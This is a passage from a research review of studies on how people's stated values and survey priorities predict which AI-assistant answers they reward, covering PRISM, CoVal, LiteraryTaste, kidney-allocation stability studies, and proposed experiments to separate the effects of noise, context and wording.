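*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in January 2026, released the criteria that participants in the 2025 study had rated and written for each prompt. For a prompt about whether universal basic income would help the US economy, for instance, some people wanted arguments on both sides, while others cared more about evidence from real trials. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this). After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and a shorter version kept at most four compatible criteria per prompt. The criteria give developers the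 reasons behind people's rankings, which the rankings alone don't show.

### From a group to one user

What a group agrees on may still be wrong for a particular user. Hitzig and colleagues tested their criteria on new answers with 685 returning participants and 297 new ones. Scores based on the criteria matched the group's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs of answers, but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects their participants' dominant views.

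Looking for consensus can also remove the information a personal assistant needs most. Anthropic's public constitution left out two statements because the two opinion groups disagreed about them. One said that AI should put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. A user's position on that trade-off is part of her value system, and an assistant would need to know it to advise her on, say, a dispute over a shared garden.

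Group results can still serve as defaults, much like a pooled reward model. The pooled network's good results in the car dilemmas support this. The procedures for respect and food donations also begin with a separate model for each person, so combining them later doesn't erase anyone's view. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate personalised models for cases where people's judgements form a cycle and no value ranks as the wisest.

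The groups were also small and unusual. All 30 people in the two studies by Blair and colleagues came from one university. In the food-rescue project, all but one of the participants were white, and the people who ate the food had no direct part in the project. People willing to attend sessions over a year probably also care more than most. These are serious problems for a policy that affects everyone, and the moral graph's representative sample addresses them only for Americans.

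They matter less for a personal assistant, because a user's model depends on her own answers and not on who else took part. It is unclear how many ordinary users would make the effort. Even among volunteers, only 7 of the 21 people in the respect study and 1 of the 9 in the car study went back to judge the first episodes again.

### Whether the results hold up in use

A user may calmly agree during an interview that the assistant should press her to see a doctor, then resent being pressed when she is in pain at two in the morning. None of the three procedures has been tested for whether users still endorse the assistant's behavior when they experience it. Blair and colleagues built reward models but didn't train an agent with them, and Lee and colleagues used past donations. When Klingefjord and colleagues published their results, they were still training a model on a larger moral graph and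 didn't know whether users would prefer it.

The indirect evidence is fairly encouraging. Nearly all PRISM-X participants stood by their earlier instructions. In the follow-up to OpenAI's study, the criteria predicted newcomers' choices between new answers about as well as they predicted the choices of the people who had written the criteria. But both studies asked people to judge answers in a research setting, where little depended on the result.

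Some people also keep changing their minds as they meet new cases. In the car study, one participant began considering new factors when the original ones didn't separate the two groups of victims, while another kept the same rules throughout. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, argue that some concerns, such as becoming dependent on a robot, emerge through interaction and change over time. We can't expect a user to raise such concerns before she has used the assistant, so it would make sense to repeat the conversation after a few weeks.

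## Do stated priorities predict which answers people reward?

Suppose the student says in a survey that safety matters most to her. If her survey answer predicts her choices, she should reward safer answers more than other people do. When Kirk and colleagues published PRISM, they noted that participants' slider answers were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for their choices. But the slider answers and the reasons are both self-reports. Chen and colleagues used the same dataset to test whether the sliders predict how participants rated answers.

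### How the test works

The analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 replies to the opening messages of their conversations. Up to four models answered each message, so Chen and colleagues could compare one person's ratings of different replies to the same message. This removes differences between harsh and generous raters, and between easy and hard questions. In a typical conversation, the best and worst replies were 52 points apart on the 100-point scale.

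The researchers first turned each participant's seven survey sliders into relative priorities. They subtracted the participant's average from each answer, as psychologists do with Schwartz's scores, then divided the result by the standard deviation of that participant's answers. If the student's sliders average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and she puts safety at 90, her priority for safety is +1.

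They then estimated how many rating points participants gave for each attribute, and whether this depended on their priorities. In simplified form:

person's weight = average weight + link × (person's priority − average priority)

The researchers measured helpfulness by how close a reply was in meaning to the participant's message. On average, a reply that was one standard deviation closer got 3.69 more points. The link for helpfulness was 0.69, so a participant whose priority for helpfulness was one unit above average would give such a reply 4.38 extra points, and a participant one unit below average would give it 3.00. If the link were zero, the slider would provide no information about the ratings. The estimates account for which model wrote each reply and where it appeared on the screen.

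### Three ways to measure an attribute

To run this test, researchers need a score for how factual or safe each reply is. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of score:

- **Text features.** A program calculated one feature of the text for each attribute. For safety, it counted warnings such as "be careful".
- **Fitted combinations.** The researchers combined those seven features with five others, such as length. They weighted the features by how well each predicted participants' own ratings of their favourite replies on the attribute.
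- **Other people's perceptions.** Each model got the average score that other participants had given its replies on the attribute. All replies from one model therefore had the same score, which the participant never saw.

The researchers built the combinations and the perception scores from one random half of the participants and tested them on the other half. The table shows the link for each attribute when the analysis included all three kinds of score.

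| Attribute | Text feature | Link with text feature | Link with fitted combination | Link with others' perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Closeness in meaning to the message | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| Fluency | No cut-off endings or repetition | −0.20 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Diversity of views | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | −0.19 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Safety | Warnings | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
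| Factuality | Numbers and capitalised words | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Creativity | Varied vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Fit with own values | Closeness to the person's self-description | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| **Average** | | **0.00** | **0.33** | **0.85** |

People's stated priorities had no average relation to what they rewarded when the analysis used text features, but there was a clear link when it used other people's perceptions. The 0.33 for the fitted combinations is less certain, because its plausible range ran from −0.10 to 0.56 when the researchers repeated the whole procedure on resampled participants.

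If participants who thought a model good on one attribute tended to think it good on all of them, the 0.85 link might reflect a general liking for good models. To check, the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute, such as a priority for safety with perceived creativity. The average link was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the right pairs in the same kind of analysis. A smaller link of 0.29 remained after they removed each model's general reputation.

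### Why the size of the gap depends on the measure

Most of the text features were poor measures of what participants perceived. The number of warnings in a reply was almost unrelated to how safe participants thought it was, and the count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual it seemed. If the student prefers an answer that tells her to ring a pharmacist before she takes the second tablet, she has rewarded safety, but a program that searches for "be careful" would give that answer a safety score of zero.

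In terms of the weighted sum, this is a failure of grounding. If the scores for safety are wrong, the estimated weight on safety will be close to zero however much the person cares about it. With the same sliders and ratings, a researcher would have concluded that people don't reward what they claim to value if they had used only text features, and the opposite if they had used only the perception scores.

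That doesn't prove that people's perceptions are the right measure. An average over many raters contains less random error than a single text feature, and this alone could strengthen the link. The fitted combinations may have a weaker link because they were especially noisy and barely predicted the perceptions of new participants. The perception scores also come only from replies that participants had picked as their favourites. The main planned test used the text features, with the perception scores planned as a secondary check. The three-way comparison was added later, so it needs repeating on new data.

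Even a link of 0.85 is small in practice. Two participants whose priorities for an attribute are two units apart will differ by only about 1.7 points in how much they reward a typical difference between models.

### Length and other things the survey left out

The survey never asked about length, but length had the strongest association with ratings. Among replies to the same message, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" with ratings 2.14 points lower. Warnings made almost no difference.

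People may have good reasons to reward length. Participants saw longer replies as more factual and thought they covered more viewpoints. Under PRISM's 50-word limit, a slightly longer reply may also have fit in another useful fact. Reply length also mattered more when the participant had written a long message or the topic was controversial.

Participants' comments about length were much more informative than their sliders. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers in the comments participants wrote after each conversation. The rules found at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. An independent reader's check suggested that the rules missed about four in five requests and that roughly a quarter of the ones they found were mistakes.

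Even with such a crude measure, people's requests tracked their ratings. Someone who asked for shorter answers in half of her other conversations, and never for longer ones, would reward length about three points less than someone who made no requests. The pattern also held for requests from earlier conversations alone, which can't be reactions to the replies being rated. Requests in the same conversation didn't show this pattern. Perhaps people complain about length when all the replies are long, so the replies differ too little in length to affect the ratings much.

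Participants' relative priorities for the seven attributes added no detectable information about how they weighted length. An assistant can therefore learn something useful by asking a user how long she wants answers to be, but it can't infer this from how she ranks factuality and creativity.

The reasons people gave for individual choices also usually agreed with their ratings of the replies, but had very little relation to the measured features of the text. Participants who said they had chosen a reply because it was helpful, for instance, had usually rated it as helpful. They answered the questions about reasons and ratings together, and the two sets had nearly the same wording, so some of the agreement may come from a wish to be consistent.

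### Predicting one person's choices

The link between stated priorities and ratings may hold on average but still be too weak to help with a particular user. Chen and colleagues tested this by predicting which of two replies a participant would rate higher in a conversation not used to train the model. A pooled model with no personal information was right 65.8% of the time. The table shows how much various changes raised or lowered that accuracy.

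| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add comments from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add the person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Add sliders, using others' perceptions | +0.02 |
| Add feature weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Add sliders, using text features | −0.23 |
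| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

Adding the best personal information produced about one extra correct prediction in 770, while using the better pooled model produced one in 90. Of the personal additions, only the comments improved accuracy by more than the margin of error, which the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. Adding demographics and experience clearly made predictions worse. The sliders were almost useless for these predictions, even with the perception scores that had produced the 0.85 link. Kirk and colleagues also found in PRISM-X that individual data added little to pooled data.

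People want different things, even though the gains were small. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter replies, other things being equal.

But a person's weights also changed from one conversation to the next. For 10 of the 12 features, including length, this variation was at least as large as the variation between people. For example, participants barely differed in how much they generally rewarded relevance to their message, but the weight each person gave it varied a lot between conversations. This fits the view that priorities depend on the situation, although most of these features are properties of a text, not values.

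Participants had a median of six conversations each, too few to learn one person's weights. When the researchers split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations with equally few conversations gave similarly low correlations even when people really did differ, such as 0.04 for length. By the standard formula for how reliability grows with more data, a reliability of 0.5 would take about 65 such conversations per person, and 0.7 would take about 150. More data may not be enough, though, since Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal adjustments among users with a median of 225 comparisons.

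### Stated tastes in fiction

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) compared what people say they like to read with what they choose. Sixty readers first answered questions about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they look for, such as rich characters or a surprising plot. Each then chose between two passages in each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from novels, short stories and poems, some written by AI. Three readers judged each pair, and they agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

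A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. Models that relied on the survey, or combined it with choices from many readers, scored between 50% and 63%. Chung and colleagues concluded that stated preferences were of limited use for predicting choices.

The difference is probably much smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers trained the personal model for ten rounds and reported the round that did best on the test choices. With only ten test choices at a time, a round can score well by luck. If a model guessed at random and its rounds were independent, its best round would score about 74% on average. Successive rounds are not independent, so the real inflation must be smaller. But a simpler method without this selection scored only 62% on the same 90 choices.

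One language model predicted 61% of readers' choices correctly, whether it read a reader's survey answers and demographic details or a profile based on 90 of the reader's choices. It might have scored about as well knowing only what most readers like. With no information about the readers, it predicted the majority's choice about 68% of the time. By a rough calculation from how often readers agreed, this would make it right about an individual reader around 60% of the time. If so, neither the survey nor the profile helped the model much in predicting how one reader differed from the rest.

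Fiction may also be an unusually hard case. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compared models trained directly on people's judgements with models limited to criteria that can be put into words. Of the seven fields, creative writing and academic peer review had the largest gaps. They studied shared tastes, but an individual's taste in stories may be just as hard to describe.

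### Asking people when they want help

PRISM and *LiteraryTaste* used texts that differed in many ways at once. For *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of 16 work emails and controlled how they differed in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs and chose which email they would rather have an AI draft. Participants then ranked the four factors by importance.

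Participants ranked urgency first, but it had no consistent effect on their choices, while effort had a strong effect. A rule based on the stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, slightly fewer than the 58.9% predicted by a rule that treated all four factors equally. A rule based on participants' actual choices predicted 61.3%.

Lai and colleagues varied urgency and effort separately, so their study is good evidence that people can be wrong about what drives their choices. Their comparison between a rule based on behaviour and one based on stated preferences is weaker. They derived the behavioural rule from the same choices it then predicted, which gave it an advantage. Their stated-preference rule gave urgency a weight of 40% and effort 30%, though participants had ranked the two almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average. The study also concerns when people want help, and people may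 know more about which answers they like.

### Showing writers an AI's values

A user's stated values might affect what she accepts from an assistant if she can see where its values differ from hers. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 149 people in India and the United States. Participants wrote two short texts on subjects such as a favourite food while GPT-4o suggested ways to continue their sentences.

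The researchers had asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values, and charted its answers. The table shows what each group saw before writing and how much of their finished text came from the AI.

| Group | Share of text from the AI |
|---|---|
| Saw no chart | 36% |
| Saw the AI's answers | 24% |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's answers | 30% |
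| Answered the questions, then saw both sets of answers side by side | 32% |

Only the group that saw the AI's answers without first giving their own differed significantly from the group that saw no chart. Comparing their values with the AI's made the least difference, although it should have helped people act on their values. Even the one significant result is uncertain, because a test of all four groups together found no significant difference in the share of AI text. The researchers also appear to have counted each person's two texts as independent observations, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

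Gao and colleagues provide little evidence that people accept or reject suggestions because of the values they report in a survey. Among people who saw a chart, those whose survey answers differed more from the AI's used less of its text. But most of the suggestions had no bearing on the values in the chart. About 70% were neutral on the importance of family, for example, and 98% on the importance of religion. Indian participants also used far more AI text than Americans did, and the analysis did not adjust for country. If Indians' survey answers were closer to the AI's, the difference between countries alone could explain the pattern.

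### An experiment that could settle the question

The PRISM results remain the most direct evidence, but they come from 2023 models whose replies had a median length of 57 words. People who prefer 70 words to 50 may not prefer 700 to 500. The data are also observational. Nobody varied length while keeping content the same, so longer replies may have been rated higher because they were better argued. Participants also stated their priorities only once, so the results can't show whether a more recent answer would have predicted their ratings better.

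Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the attributes of answers separately from their concrete features. For the student's medication question, it could use four answers, two safer and two less safe, with one long and one short answer in each pair. Pharmacists would judge the safety of each answer without knowing what participants had said or chosen, and would exclude any dangerous ones.

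Before seeing any answers, participants would say how much safety and length matter to them in general. They would also answer concrete questions, such as whether they want to be told to ring a pharmacist when the risk is small. They would then choose between answers to many different requests. On another day, they would rate how safe each answer seemed, so that they were less likely to adjust those ratings to justify their choices. The results would distinguish between three explanations:

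| What a high priority for safety predicts | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Choosing answers that pharmacists judge safer | A general survey can work if researchers measure safety well |
| Choosing only answers that the participant finds safer | People act on their priorities, but an assistant must also learn what each person counts as safe |
| Neither | General survey answers are a poor guide to what people reward |

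If the concrete questions predicted choices better than the general ones about the same attribute, developers would also know to ask about specific behaviour. The experiment would need current models, answers of ordinary length and many more than six requests per person. It would probably need fewer than the 65 conversations estimated above, because the answers in each set would differ much more in safety and length than PRISM's replies did.

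## Why a survey answer may not carry over to a task

The student said in a survey that making her own decisions matters more to her than safety, but she wanted her assistant to press her to see a doctor. Such a gap has at least five possible explanations, and each predicts different answers from her to further questions.

| Explanation | What it means for the student | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
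| The weights change with the task | Safety matters more to her when she mixes medicines than when she edits an essay | She rates values differently in different tasks, even when the same amount is at stake |
| People differ on what serves a value | She cares about safety as much as before, but thinks a bare list of options is dangerous | Her choices fit her survey answers once researchers use her own scores for the options |
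| People want something different from an assistant | She likes independence in her own life but wants a cautious assistant | Her answer depends on whether the question is about her or her assistant |
| People form the answer when asked | She had no settled view, and the survey made her think of independence | Her answers shift in a consistent direction when the wording or format changes |
| The answer is noisy | She was tired or didn't read the question closely | She changes her answer about as often when she sees the same question again |

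Several of these could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. Asking her again in each task would help if her weights change, but not if her answers are mostly noise.

### Weights that change with the task

In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed online crowdworkers, AI practitioners and a representative sample of Americans, and analysed answers from 1,263 people. Participants first picked the five most important of 12 values for AI systems in general. They then read about four specific systems, which predicted disease for a clinic, predicted loan repayments for a bank, matched adverts to viewers, and recommended films. They rated how important some values were for these systems, and said which of two conflicting values the developers should put first.

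In answer to the general question, 76% of the representative sample chose safety, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Some priorities held across most of the systems, such as privacy above performance and safety above autonomy. But people put performance above fairness for the clinic and the film service, and the reverse for the bank and the adverts, so any single ranking of those two values would have been wrong for two of the four systems.

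This is good evidence that average priorities depend on what the system is used for, because the researchers randomised the order of the systems and questions. It can't show that any one person's priorities changed, since each participant judged a given value or conflict for only one system. The type of system, the sample and people's backgrounds together explained only 8% of the variation in choices between performance and fairness, so knowing the task would help an assistant only slightly in predicting one person's answer.

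The weights may not have changed. Someone with fixed weights could put fairness first at the bank because more fairness is at stake there. An unfair bank can leave someone without a home, while an unfair list of films does little harm. Participants also rated both safety and autonomy as more important for the clinic than for the bank, but their choices between these two values did not clearly differ from one setting to the other. High stakes may raise the ratings of many values without changing their order.

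In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) used a much longer list of values, 56 from Schwartz's theory. They gave each of 112 people from seven countries one scenario in which an AI assists with writing, teaching, public services or healthcare. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the assistant should align with each value, from −2 to 2, or marked the value as irrelevant. The researchers concluded that values differ between contexts and that developers need to take context into account.

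The study is too small to support much of that conclusion, because only 28 people saw each scenario. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two scenarios' averages would have a standard error of √(2/28), or 0.27, so only gaps of more than about half a point would be statistically significant. Comparing 56 values across six pairs of scenarios gives 336 comparisons, and about 17 of them would reach significance even if the scenario made no difference. Shen and colleagues also focused on how far people's ratings differed from language models' ratings, and did not test whether people's own ratings changed with the scenario.

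The research on value states and the experiment with the mine did follow the same people across situations, but the amount at stake varied in those studies too.

### Different beliefs about what serves a value

Changing only how a choice is described can reverse its link to a value. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, showed this in an experiment with 1,724 people, most of them in the United States. Participants filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, then read about three decisions: whether to hire an immigrant, share a ride with a stranger, and take a training course. For each decision, the researchers randomly gave them a neutral description, one that presented the act as serving a particular value, or one that presented it as harming that value.

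The table shows how many points a person's attitude to the act rose, on a seven-point scale, for each extra point on the value.

| Act and value | Described as serving the value | Neutral | Described as harming the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring the immigrant (equality and justice) | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.32 |
| Sharing the ride (personal security) | 0.22 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| Taking the course (following rules) | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

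Random assignment made the groups' values similar on average, so the reversals must come from what people read about the act. If half a population believed that hiring the applicant served equality and the other half believed the opposite, the two slopes, 0.46 and −0.32, would average only 0.07. A researcher who measured only values and attitudes would conclude that equality hardly matters in hiring, although it mattered to both halves.

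People also brought their own beliefs to the neutral descriptions. Those who valued security more were less willing to share the ride even when the researchers said nothing about how the stranger drove, presumably because they already thought such rides were unsafe.

The descriptions differed in their facts as well as in how they related to the value. In the version meant to make hiring the immigrant seem unjust, a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment, which gives people several reasons to reject him. The experiment therefore clearly shows what happens when people believe different things about an act's consequences, but it is weaker evidence about people who know the same facts and disagree about what a value requires.

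Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) studied what people have in mind when they think of a value in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. They asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values were important. The researchers expected large differences between countries but found few, mainly because answers varied so much within each country. Only 11 of the 23 values had an example that at least half the participants in any one country mentioned. For honesty, 58% of the British participants wrote about relationships, but no example reached 50% in Brazil or India.

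A second study suggests that people can recognise examples they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Hanel and colleagues gave 138 examples to students in Brazil and the United Kingdom and asked which of six values each one promoted. Brazilian students matched 94 to the intended value, and British students matched 110 of the 137 they saw. In a few cases, though, the two groups differed sharply. For "travelling", 84% of Brazilians chose pleasure and 75% of British students chose freedom. For living your own life and not following the crowd, 84% of Brazilians chose self-discipline and 83% of British students chose freedom.

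Translation may explain some of these exceptions, and the poor quality of many Indian answers makes comparisons with India unreliable. But variation within countries matters more for an assistant. Two users from the same town may give safety the same rating while one is thinking of side effects and the other of identity theft. If the survey gave a concrete example of safety, both would probably recognise it as one and could rate the same thing.

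The same problem arises with truthfulness, which 49% of PRISM participants asked for in their written instructions, often meaning different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some wanted expert consensus, some wanted unpopular views, and others wanted the assistant to gather information from all sides so that they could judge for themselves. A smaller group trusted processes such as peer review. Many wanted the assistant to admit when it was unsure.

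People often said what the assistant should do by default and what it could do on request, such as never sounding human "unless otherwise asked". A slider for human-like behaviour would record only one number for the person who said this, and that number would be wrong whenever she asked for a role-play. The researchers don't report how many people made such distinctions, and fewer might have done so if the question hadn't invited them to describe different behaviour in different contexts.

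Researchers face this difficulty too when they sort people's words into values. When two people independently coded a tenth of the instructions, their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who turned written instructions into value scores would therefore mix some of the coders' own interpretation with the users'.

### What people want from an assistant and for themselves

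A mountaineer may value daring in her own life and still want her assistant to be careful with her bank account. If many users are like her, an assistant that relies on a general values survey could act against their wishes even if the survey describes them accurately.

People seem to want some things specifically from AI. In the instructions PRISM participants wrote, 18% objected to an assistant that was biased or tried to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Nobody asked for an assistant that pursued wealth, social recognition or self-respect. Many participants in Shen and colleagues' study likewise called values such as ambition, wealth and an exciting life irrelevant to AI, with explanations such as "AI is robots".

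These answers are limited evidence of how people want an assistant to help them, because people may have been describing the character they want the assistant itself to have. Someone who cares about wealth may see no point in an ambitious chatbot but still want its help earning more. To test this explanation, researchers would have to ask the same person how much wealth matters in her own decisions and how much weight the assistant should give wealth when advising her.

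Experiments in which people train an AI come closer to a direct test, because they compare what people do with and without an AI learning from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything if it is rejected. The 213 participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session.

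Those participants rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) but no more of the fair ones. The increase in rejections of unfair offers was a little over a third of a standard deviation. In a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when they would never meet the AI and only other people would benefit, so wanting better offers for themselves in future can't be the whole explanation.

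However, teaching the AI cost participants very little. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents. People might be less willing to teach an assistant if it meant accepting a worse answer to an urgent question.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, a later paper covering five studies, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) again found that people changed their behaviour to teach an AI. Participants who had trained an AI kept up the new behaviour afterwards, which the researchers took as a sign of habit.

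If users treat their assistants this way, they may give a thumbs-down more because of how they think an assistant ought to behave than because they disliked the answer. A user might enjoy a flattering reply but reject it because she doesn't want the assistant to become a flatterer. Her ratings would then differ from her private choices, and a developer would have to know which to learn from. But the experiments compare two kinds of choice about fairness in a game about money. They don't show that people's values for themselves differ from their values for an assistant.

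This explanation also fits poorly with the results from PRISM. Its survey sliders were already about what matters in an AI model, but participants' answers still predicted little about which replies an individual would prefer.

### Answers that people form when asked

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a complete ranking of their options. On this view, they construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant, so the question partly determines their answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the ratings that developers use to train AI.

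The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. People choose one option when they compare two directly, but give the other a higher number when they value each separately. Suppose someone can have one of two lottery tickets:

| Ticket | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout | Her choice | Her selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | $10 | $9 | Preferred | $8 |
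| Long shot | 10% | $90 | $9 | Rejected | $12 |

A person might prefer a lottery ticket with a good chance of a small prize to one with a small chance of a large prize, yet ask $4 more to sell the second ticket. No single estimate of what each ticket is worth to her fits both answers. A common explanation is that people focus on the size of the prize when naming a price and on the chance of winning when choosing.

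In a values survey, people usually rate one value at a time, as in the pricing question, while a task is more like the choice. The student might therefore rate independence higher and still choose the safer answer, however carefully she responds. She might even repeat both answers a week later. The food-rescue staff member whose priorities changed with the format of the questions may be an example of this.

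Judgments of AI answers show a similar pattern. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings and rankings of the same answers led to contradictory preferences in about 60% of cases. Ties may explain some of these contradictions. Human raters judged two answers equal in 41% of cases when they scored them separately and in 31% when they ranked them, so some people may have noticed small differences only when they compared the answers directly.

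A person's answer may also change with the wording of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. It included three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 71% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request. But nobody in the dataset rated identical wording twice, so some of these differences may be noise.

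People may also barely remember the preferences they express. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments in which annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their preferences between AI answers. The annotators could have had no firm preference to begin with, or they could have missed the swap because they weren't paying attention.

Constructed answers can still be informative. If the student chooses the doctor's visit under three of four wordings, she probably has a weak preference for it. Some of what people want from AI also seems settled, since PRISM-X participants made few changes to instructions they had written two years earlier. The idea that users construct their answers is most plausible for questions they have never had to think about.

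### Answers that change when nothing else does

Before researchers attribute a changed answer to the task or the wording, they need to know how often people change their answers to an identical question. Much of the best evidence concerns kidney transplants. In two studies, of 30 and 82 people, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain. Participants answered in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up in every session, with only the order of the information changed.

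Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with 404 people completing three to five sessions. The closest equivalent for AI answers is a small check in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

| What people judged | Study | How often they changed |
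|---|---|---|
| Kidney cases on which nearly everyone agrees | Boerstler and colleagues, larger study | 1% or less |
| Kidney cases on which people disagree | Boerstler and colleagues, both studies | 10% to 18% |
| Kidney cases of varying difficulty | Keswani and colleagues | 6% to 20% |
| AI answers, one "much better" at first | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 26% |
| AI answers, one "slightly better" at first | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 41% |

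The kidney figures look lower partly because they show how often people departed from their own most common answer, while the figures for AI answers show how often two answers differed. If each answer is independent, someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time will give two different answers 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). That is close to the 26% for strong preferences between AI answers, though a sample of ten people is too small to give a precise figure.

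In both kidney studies, people changed their answers more often when they found a case difficult. This is a problem for value elicitation, because an assistant mostly needs to know a user's values when those values conflict. It can easily learn that a user prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, but her choice between independence and safety may vary from day to day.

Noise does not explain all of the changes. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models' predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Disagreement caused only by noise would not grow with time. Some participants had started to consider fewer features of the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. An assistant should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but it can't tell them apart from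 the choices alone.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in PRISM. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the ratings were at least 15 points apart. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But participants rated several replies to each message together, so a reply's score might have depended on how good the others were. The researchers attribute most of the differences between ratings of identical exchanges to people having no real preference. They based this largely on judging whether the content gave people anything to care about, which doesn't test the explanation.

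The researchers' headline rate for PluriHarms, 36%, is too high to use as a measure of noise because it includes pairs of requests that they thought should receive different ratings. For pairs with the same meaning, the rate was about 29%.

Noise can also bias the results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of participants rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Leaving out the least consistent people changed the majority's verdict on 19% of requests. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

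Noise can make a survey look irrelevant even when it measures the right thing. By the standard formula, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

true correlation × √(reliability of the survey × reliability of the task measure)

Schwartz's scales have an average reliability of 0.72. In PRISM, the weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.02, which implies a reliability of about 0.04 for all the conversations together. Even if a person's survey priorities matched her priorities in the task perfectly, the measured correlation would then be only √(0.72 × 0.04), or 0.17. Noise could therefore explain much of the failure to predict individuals in PRISM, although real changes in a person's weights between conversations would have the same effect.

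But random noise can't explain why people as a group put fairness first for a bank and performance first for a clinic, or why a new description of a job applicant reversed the effect of valuing equality. Those patterns require a change in what people weigh or what they believe.

### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Most of these studies compared different people in different contexts, or changed several things at once. A better experiment would ask the same people matched questions and change one thing at a time.

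Testing whether a survey answer carries over to different tasks would require tasks that involve the same risk. For example, a new painkiller, a mountain hike and a street-food tour could each carry a 1 in 100 chance of a day in bed. In each case, the assistant could either list the options or press the user towards the safest one. Comparing essay editing with choosing a medicine wouldn't work, because a bad edit can't make anyone ill.

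Participants would rate how much independence and safety matter to them in general and in each task. They would also choose between the two responses and score how well each response serves each value. Some questions would come up twice in the same session, with other questions in between, and all of them would return a week later. The researchers would randomise the order and compare how often answers changed:

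| What differs between two questions | What frequent changes would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing, within one session | The answers are noisy |
| Nothing, but a week has passed | People's views have also changed, if there are more changes than within a session |
| The wording, or rating instead of choosing | People partly form their answers when asked |
| "In your own decision" or "in your assistant's advice" | People want something different from an assistant |
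| The task, with the same stated risk | The weights depend on the task |

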